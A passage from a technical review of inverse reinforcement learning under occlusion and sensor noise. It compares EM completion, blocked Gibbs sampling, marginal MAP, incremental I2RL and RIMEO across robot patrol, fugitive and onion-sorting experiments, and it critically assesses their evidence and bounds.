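More seriously, the timing model depended on knowing the grips. According to the dissertation's appendix, Bogert calculated the probability of each duration from the recorded trajectories, assuming that he knew the true action. The learner didn't see which grip the person used on each ball, but it received timing probabilities calculated from that information. For the hospital robot, this would mean measuring the porter's grip for a while, perhaps with a pressure-sensing glove, before relying on timing alone. The experiment supports the method when such a calibration is available, but doesn't show that a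 robot can discover an unrecorded grip from video and motion capture alone.

The physical test was also simplified. The arm had no force sensor, so Bogert defined a "firm" grip as one that closed the gripper further than a "soft" grip. He used balls of about the same size, with foam and scouring pads as the hard ones and modelling dough as the soft ones.

### Different starts, different answers

A method that can settle on several answers needs a good way to choose among them. Bogert and colleagues use restarts and the highest-entropy rule, but don't report how often the runs disagreed. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which processes observations as they arrive, and *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) use the same rule.

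Most of the evidence for the rule comes from outside IRL. Wang and colleagues tested it on mixture models, which sort unlabelled measurements into groups. They fitted the models from 300 random starts and compared the highest-entropy result with the highest-likelihood one. The entropy rule gave better estimates from small samples in all four simulated settings, but in two of them likelihood did slightly better with more than about 500 or 1,000 measurements. On a standard set of flower measurements with the species labels removed, the entropy rule grouped 12% of the flowers wrongly, compared with 24% for likelihood.

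Those results make the rule reasonable when the record is short. But entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, so the rule can select weights that fit the record badly. In the example of paired grips, it would select the share of 0.5 if any run ended there. EM stays at that point only if it starts exactly there, with a weight of zero. Zero is a natural default in a program, so it is better to start from random values. Even if no run ends at 0.5, the rule can't separate 0.8 from 0.2, because they have the same entropy and fit the record equally well.

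A convex problem would be better, because the search could not get stuck at a poor local optimum. But Guo and Schuurmans show in *Convex Relaxations of Latent Variable Training* that any convex relaxation of EM that still depends on the values of the hidden variables must give trivial results. They avoid this by modelling which cases share a hidden value, rather than the value itself. That might help a robot group boxes by grip, but the robot would still have to find out which group had the gentle grip.

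### When the dynamics are wrong

EM also requires a known model of how actions lead to outcomes. Bogert and colleagues respond that nearly all IRL methods have this requirement, and they cite Bogert and Doshi's work on estimating transitions from shared components as a way to relax it.

The assumption matters more here than in ordinary IRL, because the robot uses the dynamics to infer what was hidden. Suppose the robot's figure for gentle boxes is right, but the porter is slow with half of the boxes he grips firmly, not the 30% the robot assumes. A record of 7 slow boxes in 10 then means that two-thirds of his grips were gentle, and the true weight is ln 2, or 0.69. The robot would still infer 1.39, exactly twice the true value. It could not detect the error from the record, because its model also predicts 70% slow boxes. If the robot had seen the grips, it would have counted them correctly,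 whatever it believed about timing.

Recent work still often assumes known dynamics. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) applies EM to a demonstrator who may switch between several rewards during a task. The observer sees his states and actions but not which reward he is pursuing, and the inner step that fits the rewards requires the transition probabilities. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) tries to recover unrecorded actions and their effects together, using differences between demonstrators.

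### Learning from a record the model has completed

The most natural worry is that this view is circular. The robot uses its current estimate of the porter's reward to guess his grips, then learns his reward from those guesses. If its initial estimate is that he likes to be gentle, it will fill the record with gentle grips.

Bogert, Gui and Doshi accept that the filled-in counts depend on the model, and argue that this is unavoidable. Their answer is that the true model passes the test. With unlimited data, P̃(Y) equals the true Pr(Y), so under the true model

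Σ_Y Pr(Y) Σ_Z Pr(Z|Y) f(Y ∪ Z) = Σ_X Pr(X) f_X.

The filled-in counts then equal the expected counts. Counts based on the most likely labels generally differ from the expected counts, so more data can't correct them.

This is a good reason to prefer averaging to labelling, but it shows only that the truth is one of the solutions. The visible record resolves the circularity. In the box example, a robot that starts from a gentle share of 0.95 would expect 77.5% of boxes to be slow. Only 70% are slow, so EM lowers the share each round until it reaches 0.80, the same answer it reaches when it starts from 0.50.

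If the porter took equally long with either grip, the visible record couldn't be used to correct the starting guess. Each E-step would return the share it began with, so EM would stop after one round. Filled-in grips aren't extra observations, and the robot should be no more confident than the timing data justify. Running EM from several starting guesses gives a partial check. If the runs end with very different shares but explain the record equally well, the record isn't enough to determine the share.

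*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It estimates how much the record's gaps could matter when the demonstrator had information that wasn't recorded, without trying to reconstruct each missing value. For example, on two mornings that look identical to the robot, the porter may take different routes because a nurse has told him about a delay. The method gives each recorded path one latent factor that stands for everything missing from it, and uses this factor to make the estimate. The higher the estimate, the less confidence we can have in conclusions drawn from the record.

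## Whether filling in hidden steps is worth its cost

An observer that leaves out hidden steps wastes evidence. If the porter goes behind the fire door and comes out five minutes later at the far end of the building, the time and place of his return are clues to what he did in between. An observer that averages over the possibilities can use those clues, but it has to consider everything he might have done, and if its model of him is poor, it will learn from bad guesses about what he did.

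The number of ways to fill a gap grows exponentially with its length. Suppose the hidden wing has ten junctions and the porter has three choices at each, giving 30 combinations of place and action per step. A gap of ten steps can then be filled in about 590 trillion ways. If two porters are out of sight together, that number is squared. Most of these sequences are impossible, since nobody can jump between distant junctions, but a program that lists them all still has to rule them out.

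Prashant Doshi, a computer scientist at the University of Georgia, and several co-authors have tried three ways to reduce the computation. They sample some of the completions, sum over them while searching directly for the reward, or process the record a small part at a time.

### Sampling completions in blocks

Bogert and Doshi (2017), in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, wanted to use EM on the two-robot patrol, where both robots spend most of their time out of the observer's view. The records run to 180 steps, so listing every way to fill in the hidden steps is infeasible. The standard shortcut is the forward-backward algorithm, which passes along the gap in both directions and combines the observer's information from before and after each hidden step. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the gap but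 exponentially with the number of robots. With 100 hidden states and four actions per robot, one robot has 400 combinations at each step and two robots have 160,000.

Gibbs sampling is cheaper. The sampler fills every hidden state and action with a guess, then goes through them repeatedly, drawing a new value for each one given the current values around it. For a robot on its own, the probability of a new value for the hidden state s_t is proportional to

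T(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t) · π(a_t|s_t) · T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

These factors are the chance of arriving in that state, of choosing the current action there, and of reaching the next state from it. When two robots are close enough to interact, the formula also includes the other robot's state and action. If the sampler can reach every completion and runs for long enough, it draws each one roughly in proportion to its probability. The observer can then average the feature counts of the sampled paths.

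Drawing one value at a time can leave the sampler stuck. Suppose the observer loses sight of a patroller for one step and then sees it in cell 6. Either it was in cell 5 and moved forward, or it was already in cell 6 and stopped. In Bogert and Doshi's model, an action has its intended result 92.5% of the time, and the results of the other three actions share the remaining 7.5%. If the sampler starts with the first explanation and changes only the cell, the patroller must have tried to leave cell 6 and failed. If it changes only the action, the patroller must have tried to stop in cell 5 and rolled forward. Other things being equal, each of these is 37 times less likely than either of the original explanations, so the sampler will rarely switch between them.

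A block is a group of hidden values that the sampler redraws together. With the cell and the action in one block, the sampler can switch between the two good explanations in a single draw. Bogert and Doshi's basic scheme puts one robot's state and action at one time step into a block and alternates between the robots, holding one at its current guess while it redraws the other. Each draw takes account of the other robot but involves only 400 combinations in the example above. They also tried blocks of both robots at one step and of one robot for three steps. Larger blocks let the sampler make bigger changes, but each draw takes longer. Blocks of both robots for three steps were so slow that they abandoned them.

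Sampling in blocks doesn't guarantee that the sampler will reach every plausible completion, because a robot can move only to neighbouring cells. Bogert and Doshi therefore restart the sampler repeatedly and average the results until the average stabilises.

They also save time in the M-step. The observer would normally compute how often its model would send the patroller to each state, but they take those frequencies from the completed record instead. The fit then depends on what the patroller did in each state it visited, with no direct check that the model would have sent it there.

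### Sampling against leaving steps out

The patrol experiment compares these samplers with IRL*, which leaves hidden steps out of both counts. Every method was given the patrollers' behaviour when they meet, so none had an advantage there. The observer watched for at most six minutes and had 25 minutes in all to learn, plan and reach its goal. Bogert and Doshi ran each method 230 times at each level of visibility, from about 10% of the patrol in view to all of it.

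When little of the patrol was visible, the basic blocks predicted the patrollers' actions most accurately, by a statistically significant margin. The results of IRL* also varied much more from run to run. As more of the patrol came into view, the other methods caught up. The basic blocks matched or beat IRL* at getting the observer to its goal unseen, although IRL* ran out of time least often, with the basic blocks close behind.

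Sampling in larger blocks did badly because it often did not finish in time when much of the patrol was hidden. Sampling one value at a time came second among the sampling methods. A more thorough method of filling in hidden steps can therefore do worse than a crude one if the observer has a deadline.

Bogert and Doshi ran each method ten times with physical robots after 45, 180 and 360 seconds of watching, with visibility as low as in the hardest simulations. Success rates were close to the simulated ones at 45 and 180 seconds. At 360 seconds, the sampling methods did better than they had in simulation. Bogert and Doshi suggest this was because the simulated observer shared its computer with the simulator and the patrollers' software. If so, the simulations overstate how long filling in gaps takes, but ten runs are too few to say by how much.

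They expect the method to cope with more robots, but the patrol task can't test this because, with three or more patrollers, the observer rarely reached its goal even when it had learned their behaviour accurately.

### Summing out the gap

Suresh and Doshi (2022), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, combine EM's two steps in a single search. MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", which means choosing the reward with the highest probability given the record and a prior belief about the weights. "Marginal" means that the method sums over whatever the observer didn't see. The objective is

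θ* = argmax_θ P(θ) Π_Y Σ_Z Σ_τ P(o₁, …, o_T, τ | θ).

Here P(θ) is the prior and Y is one recorded path. Z ranges over the readings the sensor might have given during the hidden steps, and τ ranges over the true sequences of states and actions. Each term in the sum is

P(o₁, …, o_T, τ | θ) = P(s₁) · Π_t π(a_t|s_t; θ) · Π_t T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) · Π_t O(s_t, a_t, o_t),

where O is the observation model, which Suresh and Doshi assume the observer knows. The formula therefore handles missing steps and wrong readings together. In principle the sum over Z makes no difference, because the probabilities of all possible readings at a step add up to one. A hidden step then contributes no sensor term, and the observer relies on the policy and the dynamics.

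Suresh and Doshi's 2021 preprint of the paper derives the gradient. Up to a term for the first action, the gradient for one recorded path amounts to

∇ log P(Y|θ) = Σ_τ P(τ|Y; θ) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t; θ),

∇ log π(a|s; θ) = β [ ∇Q(s, a) − Σ_a′ π(a′|s) ∇Q(s, a′) ].

The number β sets how consistently the demonstrator chooses good actions, and ∇Q(s, a) is the total of each feature the observer expects after action a. If the action he took leads to less crowding than his average alternative, the update lowers the crowd weight. When the observer is unsure which action he took, it averages this adjustment over the possible paths, weighted by their probability. So the method still fills in the hidden steps, as EM does, but as part of computing the gradient.

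Without a prior, it gives the same answer as EM for the boxes in the previous section, a gentle share of 80%, since both methods look for the weight that makes the visible record most probable. The prior changes this. If it is a Gaussian centred on indifference with a variance of 1, the estimated share drops to 61%. With 100 boxes in the same proportions, it is 75%. (Suresh and Doshi print the gradient of the log prior as −(θ − μ)/2σ², but the correct denominator is σ². Using their version would halve the influence of the prior.)

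Two shortcuts account for most of the reduction in computation. One narrows down the hidden steps, Z, by searching forwards from the last reading before the gap and backwards from the first reading after it, then keeping only the possibilities that both searches reach. If each step allows three possibilities, a one-way search through a ten-step gap has to follow 59,049 branches, while two searches of five steps follow 486 in total. The computation still grows exponentially, but with half the length of the gap. If the reading at either end is wrong, the search can discard possibilities that fit the true path.

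The other shortcut uses Ng and Russell's description of the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. If a small change in the weights leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the method reuses a stored gradient instead of computing a new one.

### Tests on a fugitive and on onions

Suresh and Doshi first used a larger version of the fugitive simulation, with 16 sectors, two of which the fugitive avoids. In the noisy condition, when he is at his goal, a hidden tunnel makes the sensor place him in the neighbouring sector 30% of the time. They hid between 10% and 40% of the record and averaged the results over ten batches of ten paths.

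The experiments compared marginal MAP with EM, extended with the same observation model, and with an ordinary MAP method that ignores both hidden steps and noise. Inverse learning error rose for all three methods as more steps were hidden, most for ordinary MAP and least for marginal MAP. The difference between marginal MAP and EM was largest when the readings were noisy. EM was slightly faster.

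The noise-free runs are the fairer test of filling in gaps, because on noisy data the simpler method also makes errors by treating every reading as correct. Marginal MAP had the lowest error in the noise-free runs too, but its prior was centred on −1, close to the true weights of −0.5 and −1 for the two avoided sectors. EM had no such prior, so its higher error doesn't show that alternating between completion and fitting is worse than doing both at once. In one noisy example, marginal MAP ranked the three weights correctly but gave the goal a weight of 0.69 instead of the true 0.1.

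Suresh and Doshi's main test used a robot arm that learned to sort onions from watching a person. The person picks up each onion, inspects it, and puts it in a bin if it is blemished or back on the conveyor if it isn't. A depth camera records the scene, and two neural networks identify the onions and the state of the task. They estimated that about 30% of the readings were wrong. Steps went missing when somebody walked in front of the camera. The model has 48 states, five actions and six features, including one for putting a bad onion in the bin and one for putting a good onion there.

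They recorded 12 demonstrations and deleted further steps at random to test heavier occlusion. Marginal MAP again had the lowest error, and it was more than ten times faster than EM. Its running time rose roughly linearly with the share of steps hidden, even though the search takes exponential time, probably because random deletions make short gaps. If 40% of steps are deleted at random, the average gap is only about 1.7 steps long, whereas somebody standing in front of the camera would hide many steps in a row. These running times are therefore little evidence of how long the method would take on long gaps.

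The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy:

| Method | Bad onions in bin | Good onions in bin | Good onions left | Bad onions left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal MAP | 23 | 2 | 18 | 7 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| EM | 16 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of binned onions that were bad, and recall is the share of bad onions that reached the bin. Marginal MAP sorted 41 of 50 onions correctly and EM sorted 31 of 50, a difference just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the two runs used different mixes, with 30 bad onions in one and 25 in the other. The arm's camera can also misclassify an onion when the policy is right, and the comparison used only one learned policy from each method.

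This result also has little to do with hidden steps. The 12 recordings averaged four hidden steps out of 135, or about 3%, so the arm's performance depended far more on how each method handled wrong readings. The value of β behind the result is also uncertain, because the preprint gives 0.03 and the published paper gives 0.3, though both report identical sorting counts.

### Learning in instalments

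An observer that has to act soon can't always wait for a full record, and rerunning EM every time a few more steps arrive is wasteful. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion*, propose incremental IRL, or I2RL, which divides learning into sessions. Each session starts from the weights that the last one produced, fills in the gaps in the new paths only, and adds the result to a running average:

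f̂_{1:i} = ( n_{1:i−1} f̂_{1:i−1} + n_i f̂_i ) / ( n_{1:i−1} + n_i )

Here n_i is the number of paths in session i, f̂_i is their average feature count after completion, and the subscript 1:i means all sessions up to i. The observer then refits the weights to the new average. It needs to keep only that average, the number of paths so far and the latest weights, so it can discard the old recordings.

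The disadvantage is that it never revises its old completions. Suppose the robot sees the porter's ten boxes in two sessions of five, with three slow boxes in the first and four in the second. After the first session, the robot estimates a gentle share of 0.60. After the second, it averages that figure with its estimate for the new boxes and gets about 0.68, while EM on all ten boxes gives 0.80. If the sessions come in the opposite order, the robot concludes that he grips every box gently. Larger sessions would reduce this problem.

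Arora and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the record rises from one session to the next, provided that the observer already has far more paths than the new session adds. They also bound how far the learned weights can fall short of the true ones in explaining the visible record. With K features, and with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_s, the shortfall in log-likelihood is at most

2K(ε + ε_s) / (1 − γ), where δ = 2K exp(−2nε²) and δ_s = 2K exp(−2n_s ε_s²).

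Here n is the number of paths and n_s is the number of sampled completions. The tolerance ε covers error from having few paths, and ε_s covers error from sampling few completions. In the patrol, with six features, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and ε_s = 0.05, an observer needs 239 paths and 957 samples to be 80% confident.

But with those values the bound is 180. Each path had five steps, with four possible actions at each, so an observer that predicted actions at random would fall short by at most 5 ln 4, or about 7, per path. The bound doesn't grow with the number of paths, so it presumably applies to the average path. If so, it allows results far worse than random guessing.

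Its conditions are also hard to meet. The proof requires independent sessions. They would be independent if each began from the same state, but the patrols run continuously, so each five-step piece starts roughly where the last one ended. The proof also treats the difference between completed and true counts as sampling error, which shrinks as the observer draws more completions. This is correct only if the completions are drawn from the right distribution. If the observer's current weights are wrong, drawing more completions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

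### How instalments did in the patrol

The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. Arora and colleagues compared I2RL with EM run on the whole record, gave both methods the same data, and averaged the results over 100 trials. With 30% or 70% of the patrol visible, the two methods learned about equally well, although I2RL was slightly worse at first. I2RL was up to four times faster, and its speed advantage grew as the record got longer. Starting each session from random weights removed part of the time saving.

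The speed mattered because the observer had a time limit, which ranged from 1,650 seconds with 30% visible down to 110 seconds with everything visible. When visibility was low, EM ran out of time in more than half of its runs, while I2RL rarely did. With everything visible, I2RL reached the goal unseen in about 65% of runs, while EM never exceeded 40% at any visibility. The difference at full visibility comes from speed, not better completions, because there are no hidden steps to fill in.

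In a larger simulated building, with 32% of its 192 states visible, I2RL matched EM's accuracy in much less time. With physical robots and less than 30% visibility, I2RL succeeded more often and ran out of time less often than EM, averaged over five sets of ten trials, though neither method had a high success rate. Arora and colleagues later tested patrols in buildings of different sizes and again found that I2RL had an advantage over EM.

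None of these experiments includes a method that leaves hidden steps out, so they show only that completion can be faster. The closest thing to an outside comparison is with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains one neural network to act and another to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Hiding steps hurt GAIL more than it hurt I2RL. However, GAIL chose the right action in at most 52% of states even with no steps hidden, so it may have been a poor fit for this task.

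### Which results are comparable

| Test | Share hidden | Baseline | Accuracy or success | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sampling, simulated patrol (Bogert and Doshi) | 0 to about 90% | IRL* | More accurate when most was hidden; success equal or higher | Slightly more time-outs than IRL*; 25-minute limit |
| Blocked sampling, physical patrol (Bogert and Doshi) | About 90% | IRL* | Both close to simulation at 45 and 180 seconds; sampling above its simulated rate at 360 | 25-minute limit |
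| Marginal MAP, fugitive (Suresh and Doshi) | 10–40% | EM; MAP that ignores gaps and noise | Lowest inverse learning error | Slightly slower than EM |
| Marginal MAP, onion recordings (Suresh and Doshi) | About 3%, plus random deletions | EM; MAP that ignores gaps and noise | Lowest inverse learning error | Over 10 times faster than EM |
| Marginal MAP, robot sorting (Suresh and Doshi) | About 3% | EM | 41 of 50 correct, against 31 | Not reported |
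| I2RL, simulated patrol (Arora and colleagues) | 0–70% | EM on the whole record | Similar accuracy; success up to about 65%, against 40% at most | Up to 4 times faster |
| I2RL, larger simulated patrol (Arora and colleagues) | 68% of states | EM on the whole record | Same accuracy | Much faster |
| I2RL, physical patrol (Arora and colleagues) | Over 70% | EM on the whole record | Higher success | Fewer time-outs |

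Readers can compare methods within a row but not between rows. Suresh and Doshi add up the lost value over all states, while Arora and colleagues divide it by the value of the demonstrator's policy, so their inverse learning errors are on different scales. The two sets of patrol experiments used different time limits and different reward features. All three groups of experiments ran on different computers, so comparing "ten times faster" in one row with "four times faster" in another doesn't show that marginal MAP is faster than I2RL.

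### When completion pays

Only the blocked-sampling patrol and the noise-free fugitive runs compare filling in hidden steps with leaving them out under otherwise similar conditions. Filling them in worked better in both. In the patrol, the advantage was clear when most of the route was hidden and shrank as more of it became visible. IRL* also caught up with EM in the earlier fugitive experiment with fixed cover. Leaving steps out is therefore a reasonable choice when the observer can see most of the behaviour, or when it has a fixed view that reveals what it needs to know about the hidden places.

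The time it takes to fill in hidden steps is a bigger drawback in the patrol than in many other tasks, because every minute spent computing leaves one less minute to find a safe moment to set out. The faster speed of IRL* would matter less for a hospital robot that could process the day's recordings overnight.

These experiments provide more evidence about the effort of filling in hidden steps than about the risk. In the simulations, the observer had a correct model of how actions lead to outcomes, so only errors in its reward estimate or poor sampling could make it fill in the steps wrongly. The physical patrols are a partial exception, because a model of a real robot's movements is never exact, and the sampling methods still worked well there. But none of these studies tested whether leaving hidden steps out would be safer when the observer's model is badly wrong.

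The evidence is also narrow. Doshi is an author of all three studies, and the patrol and fugitive tasks come from his earlier work with Bogert. Bogert also supplied the EM program that Suresh and Doshi used as a baseline, so they probably ran it properly, but the comparison was not independent. The tasks have at most 192 states and use hand-chosen features. A 2019 method by Mai and colleagues, who are outside this group, handles missing steps by solving a system of linear equations. According to Suresh and Doshi, it works only if the demonstrator never returns to a state, which would rule out a patrol.

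Arora (2023), in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, takes a step towards larger problems by using Gibbs sampling in a method with a neural-network reward. The method, robust-AIRL, handles wrong readings but not missing ones. It samples true paths that might have produced the readings and trains the network on its average output over those paths. The same sampler could in principle fill gaps by treating a hidden step as a reading that is equally likely in every state.

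Enumeration again requires heavy computation when states are continuous. If the sampler divides each dimension of a six-dimensional state into ten parts, there are a million cells, and it needs a probability for every combination of cell and action. Arora's alternative is to approximate each probability by a Gaussian. This takes much less computation, but it is accurate only if the demonstrator's likely actions cluster around one value. If a porter steers either left or right around a trolley, the actions form two clusters, and a Gaussian would put its peak between them.

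## Whether sensor error can be told apart from demonstrator error

Suppose the porter often passes a junction where two equally long corridors, one quiet and one crowded, lead to X-ray. The robot records him in the quiet corridor on 80% of trips. On the other 20%, either he chose the crowded corridor or the tracker confused the two. His dislike of crowds is moderate if he chose the crowded corridor on those trips, but stronger than the record suggests if the tracker was wrong.

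Let w be the reward he gains by taking the quiet corridor. Under the maximum-entropy model he takes it with probability p, where w = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the tracker swaps the corridors with probability e, the share of trips that the record shows in the quiet corridor is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Setting q to 80% gives a different weight for each error rate:

| Tracker's error rate | Trips he really took by the quiet corridor | Reward weight |
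|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| 10% | 87.5% | ln 7 = 1.95 |
| 20% | 100% | Unbounded |

An error rate between 20% and 80% could not have produced this record, but every rate from 0 to 20% fits it perfectly. More trips would confirm the 80% figure without narrowing that range.

If the robot only has to choose between these two corridors, the dispute doesn't matter, because every weight in the table favours the quiet one. It matters when the robot has to trade crowds against something else. Suppose that at another junction the same tracker shows the porter taking the shorter of two quiet routes 60% of the time, and the longer route has one extra corridor. The weights then imply that, to avoid a crowd, he would walk 3.4 extra corridors if the tracker is perfect, 3.8 if its error rate is 10%, and any number if its error rate is 20%.

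The methods for noisy readings differ mainly in what the observer must know beforehand. Kitani and colleagues fitted their sensor weights on walks with known positions, while Zheng and colleagues assumed the record was accurate and attributed every anomaly to the demonstrator.

### A patroller heard but not seen

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) give the observer a complete observation model, as Suresh and Doshi later did for marginal MAP. Their observer hides from a patrolling robot and listens to it. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so a single reading indicates how far away the patroller is. To infer what the patroller is doing, the observer also needs to know whether the sound is getting louder or fainter.

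Shahryari and Doshi therefore treat all the sound within one time step as a single observation. If the patroller moves at a constant velocity, its squared distance from the observer is a quadratic function of time t, and the loudness follows the curve

f(t) = k / (at² + bt + c).

The observer fits this curve to whatever samples it caught during the step. A patroller that approaches from four metres away at one metre per second becomes four times as loud in two seconds. Loudness stays constant both when a patroller turns on the spot and when it has stopped, so the observer needs the rest of the path to tell those two actions apart.

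The inference uses EM, as in the fourth view, except that every state and action is now hidden and the readings only make some paths more probable than others. In the corridor example, suppose the robot knows that the tracker is wrong 10% of the time, and starts with p = 0.80, the estimate it would get by assuming every reading is correct. A "quiet" reading then has a 97% chance of being right, while a "crowded" reading has a 31% chance of coming from a quiet trip. Averaging over the record raises p to 0.84. The next round gives 0.86, and the estimate converges to 0.875, the correct value for that error rate.

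Whole paths also help in interpreting individual readings, because a demonstrator's mistake, unlike most sensor errors, affects later states. A porter who turns into the crowded corridor will still be there a moment later. With p = 0.875 and an error rate of 10%, one "crowded" reading gives a 56% chance that he is in the crowded corridor. If a second, independent reading agrees, the chance rises to 92%. If it shows him in the quiet corridor, the chance drops back to 12.5%.

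At each step, the baseline in the experiments picks the state and action that make the current reading most probable, without considering the steps before and after. It then runs ordinary IRL on the result. For the corridors, this amounts to assuming a perfect tracker, which gives a weight of 1.39.

Shahryari and Doshi first simulated a drone guarding a corridor and gave the observer only the sound of its propellers. EM's advantage over the baseline grew as they added noise to the sound. In the patrol task, the observer used a range finder while the patroller was in view and a microphone at other times. They also ran EM without the microphone, treating every state and action as equally likely whenever the patroller was out of sight. EM did better with the microphone, even though its readings were poor.

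Physical robots then had 30 minutes to learn the patrol and reach the goal unseen. EM succeeded in 7 runs out of 10, the baseline in 4, and an observer that set out at a random time in 1. EM's advantage over random timing is unlikely to be due to chance, but its advantage over the baseline could easily be. A stronger baseline would have used the patroller's known dynamics to rule out impossible paths before choosing the most likely one.

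### Readings caused by other people and objects

An odd reading may also come from something other than the sensor or the demonstrator. If a nurse wears the same blue uniform as the porter, the tracker may correctly detect a blue uniform in the crowded corridor while the porter is in the quiet one.

Bogert and Doshi address this question in *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*. In a partially controlled environment, the observer has a complete list of the other people and objects that could produce readings. Each time step can contain many readings, and each reading has a hidden label that identifies its source as either the demonstrator or one item on the list. The vision system supplies a probability for each label from clues such as the size of a patch of colour. The method combines these probabilities with how well the reading fits each possible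 source.

Suppose the vision system gives a 60% chance that the uniform in the crowded corridor is the porter's. The corridor should account for 5% of the nurse's readings, and for half of the porter's if he is there but only 1% if he is elsewhere. If the robot's current estimate places him in the corridor, the chance that the reading is his rises to 94%. If it places him elsewhere, the chance falls to 23%, and the reading has much less influence on the robot's estimate of where he went.

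The procedure samples labels, states and actions in turn, uses them to update the observation model, and repeats until the model converges. It then fits the reward by EM. Without further information, a procedure that estimates both the sensor's errors and the demonstrator's could stop at any row of the table above. Bogert and Doshi narrow the possibilities by starting from calibration data. They record the demonstrator with everything else removed, when the true states and actions are known, and count how often each reading occurs in each situation. They use these counts as a prior, which they can scale down if they expect the demonstrator to look different in the real setting.

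The test used a grid of 25 cells and 40 readings at each time step, drawn equally from the demonstrator and each distracting object. An observer that knew the exact observation model but had no information about the source of each reading did very well with up to six distractors. An observer that had to learn the observation model from a good prior but had fairly reliable information about each source did almost as well, with up to 13 distractors, as one that saw the true path. With 13 distractors, only about three of the 40 readings come from the demonstrator. Knowing roughly which object produced each reading therefore helped more than knowing the exact observation model.

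A simulated robot arm sorting onions gave a similar result. The distractors were other onions, a person in the foreground, and someone behind the arm whose shirt matched its blue gripper. With hand-set source probabilities, the error was very low after four or more recordings, but more recordings didn't help when all sources had equal probabilities. They also didn't help when the observer kept only the readings most likely to come from the arm, or when it chose the most likely state and action at each step. Without distractors, every method reached zero error after two recordings.

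Bogert and Doshi also placed a mirror behind the arm. When someone blocks the view, the reflection may be the only evidence of what the arm is doing. The method can learn how reflections relate to the arm's behaviour because it keeps updating the observation model. The mirror was present whenever there were distractors, so the results don't show how much the mirror contributed.

A hospital corridor is harder to control, because the robot could list the nurses on a ward but not every visitor in a blue coat. Bogert and Doshi leave environments with an unknown set of distractors to future work.

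### Learning the observation model itself

If nobody can make a calibration recording, *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022) proposes taking the observer's error rates from the confidence scores that image-recognition networks attach to their labels. Its method, RIMEO, extends I2RL, so it also learns in sessions.

A full observation model would be far too large to estimate this way. Their onion-sorting task has 22 states and five actions, or 110 combinations, and a table giving the chance of mistaking each one for each other one would have about 12,000 entries. RIMEO instead describes every combination by eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion is blemished. Feature j has one unknown, P_j, the probability that the sensor reads it correctly. The probability of observing the combination o when the truth is g is then

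P(o|g) ≈ Π P_j × Π (1 − P_j),

where the first product covers the features on which o and g agree, and the second covers those on which they differ.

For each observed combination, RIMEO averages the network's confidence scores and requires the formula to match that average. Suppose there are two features, and readings that get both right average 0.72. Then P₁P₂ = 0.72, which many pairs of values satisfy. RIMEO picks the pair with the greatest entropy, here about 0.85 for each. If readings that get only the first feature right average 0.08, then P₁(1 − P₂) = 0.08, and the two equations give P₁ = 0.80 and P₂ = 0.90. RIMEO then uses these probabilities as the observation model in Shahryari and Doshi's method.

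Arora and colleagues compared RIMEO with three other methods on videos of a person sorting onions. RIFOM, a simpler version of their own, learns its error rates by treating the observations as the truth. The other two, maximum-likelihood IRL and adversarial IRL (AIRL), have no observation model. RIMEO's policy eventually chose the person's action in 96% of states, while RIFOM stayed around 70% and AIRL never exceeded 48%. A simulated robot arm then used each policy to sort 24 onions, half of them blemished:

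| Policy | Blemished in bin | Good in bin | Good left | Blemished left | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 7 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 19 |
| RIMEO | 8 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 19 |
| RIFOM | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 17 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| AIRL | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 13 |

The sorting test is much less decisive than the accuracy figures, since RIMEO and RIFOM differ by only two onions. In simulated data where three features were wrong 30% of the time, RIMEO's estimates of the error rates were closer to the truth than RIFOM's throughout, although they never became exact. RIMEO also did best in a simulated patrol.

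Arora and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned weights can fall short in explaining the record. It adds a term for errors in the observation model to the I2RL bound. With K reward features, m observation features, and paths of at most L steps, the shortfall in log-likelihood is at most

2K(ε + ε_s + L·m·ε_o) / (1 − γ),

where ε and ε_s are the same tolerances as before and ε_o is the largest error in the observation model. The onion task has K = 11 and m = 8. For paths of three steps, even an ε_o of 0.01 contributes at least 5.3 to the bound, whatever the discount factor. Random guessing would do better than that, so this guarantee is as weak as I2RL's.

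Its assumptions matter more than its size, and one of them is that the features are independent. Arora and colleagues found that correlations between features in the demonstrations averaged only 0.03. But positive and negative correlations can cancel out in an average, and the product formula needs the sensor's *errors* to be independent. If bad lighting causes the camera to misread both the onion's blemish and its position, the formula will underestimate how often these errors occur together.

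The proof also assumes that the averaged confidence scores approach the true error rates as the observer collects more samples. This assumption is the main weakness of learning without calibration, because a network can be wrong more often than its scores imply. If the hospital's tracker is right 90% of the time but reports 98% confidence, the robot will assume an error rate of 2% and infer a weight of 1.47 instead of 1.95. More video won't correct the error, because the average confidence will stay at 98%.

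### Noise in adversarial IRL

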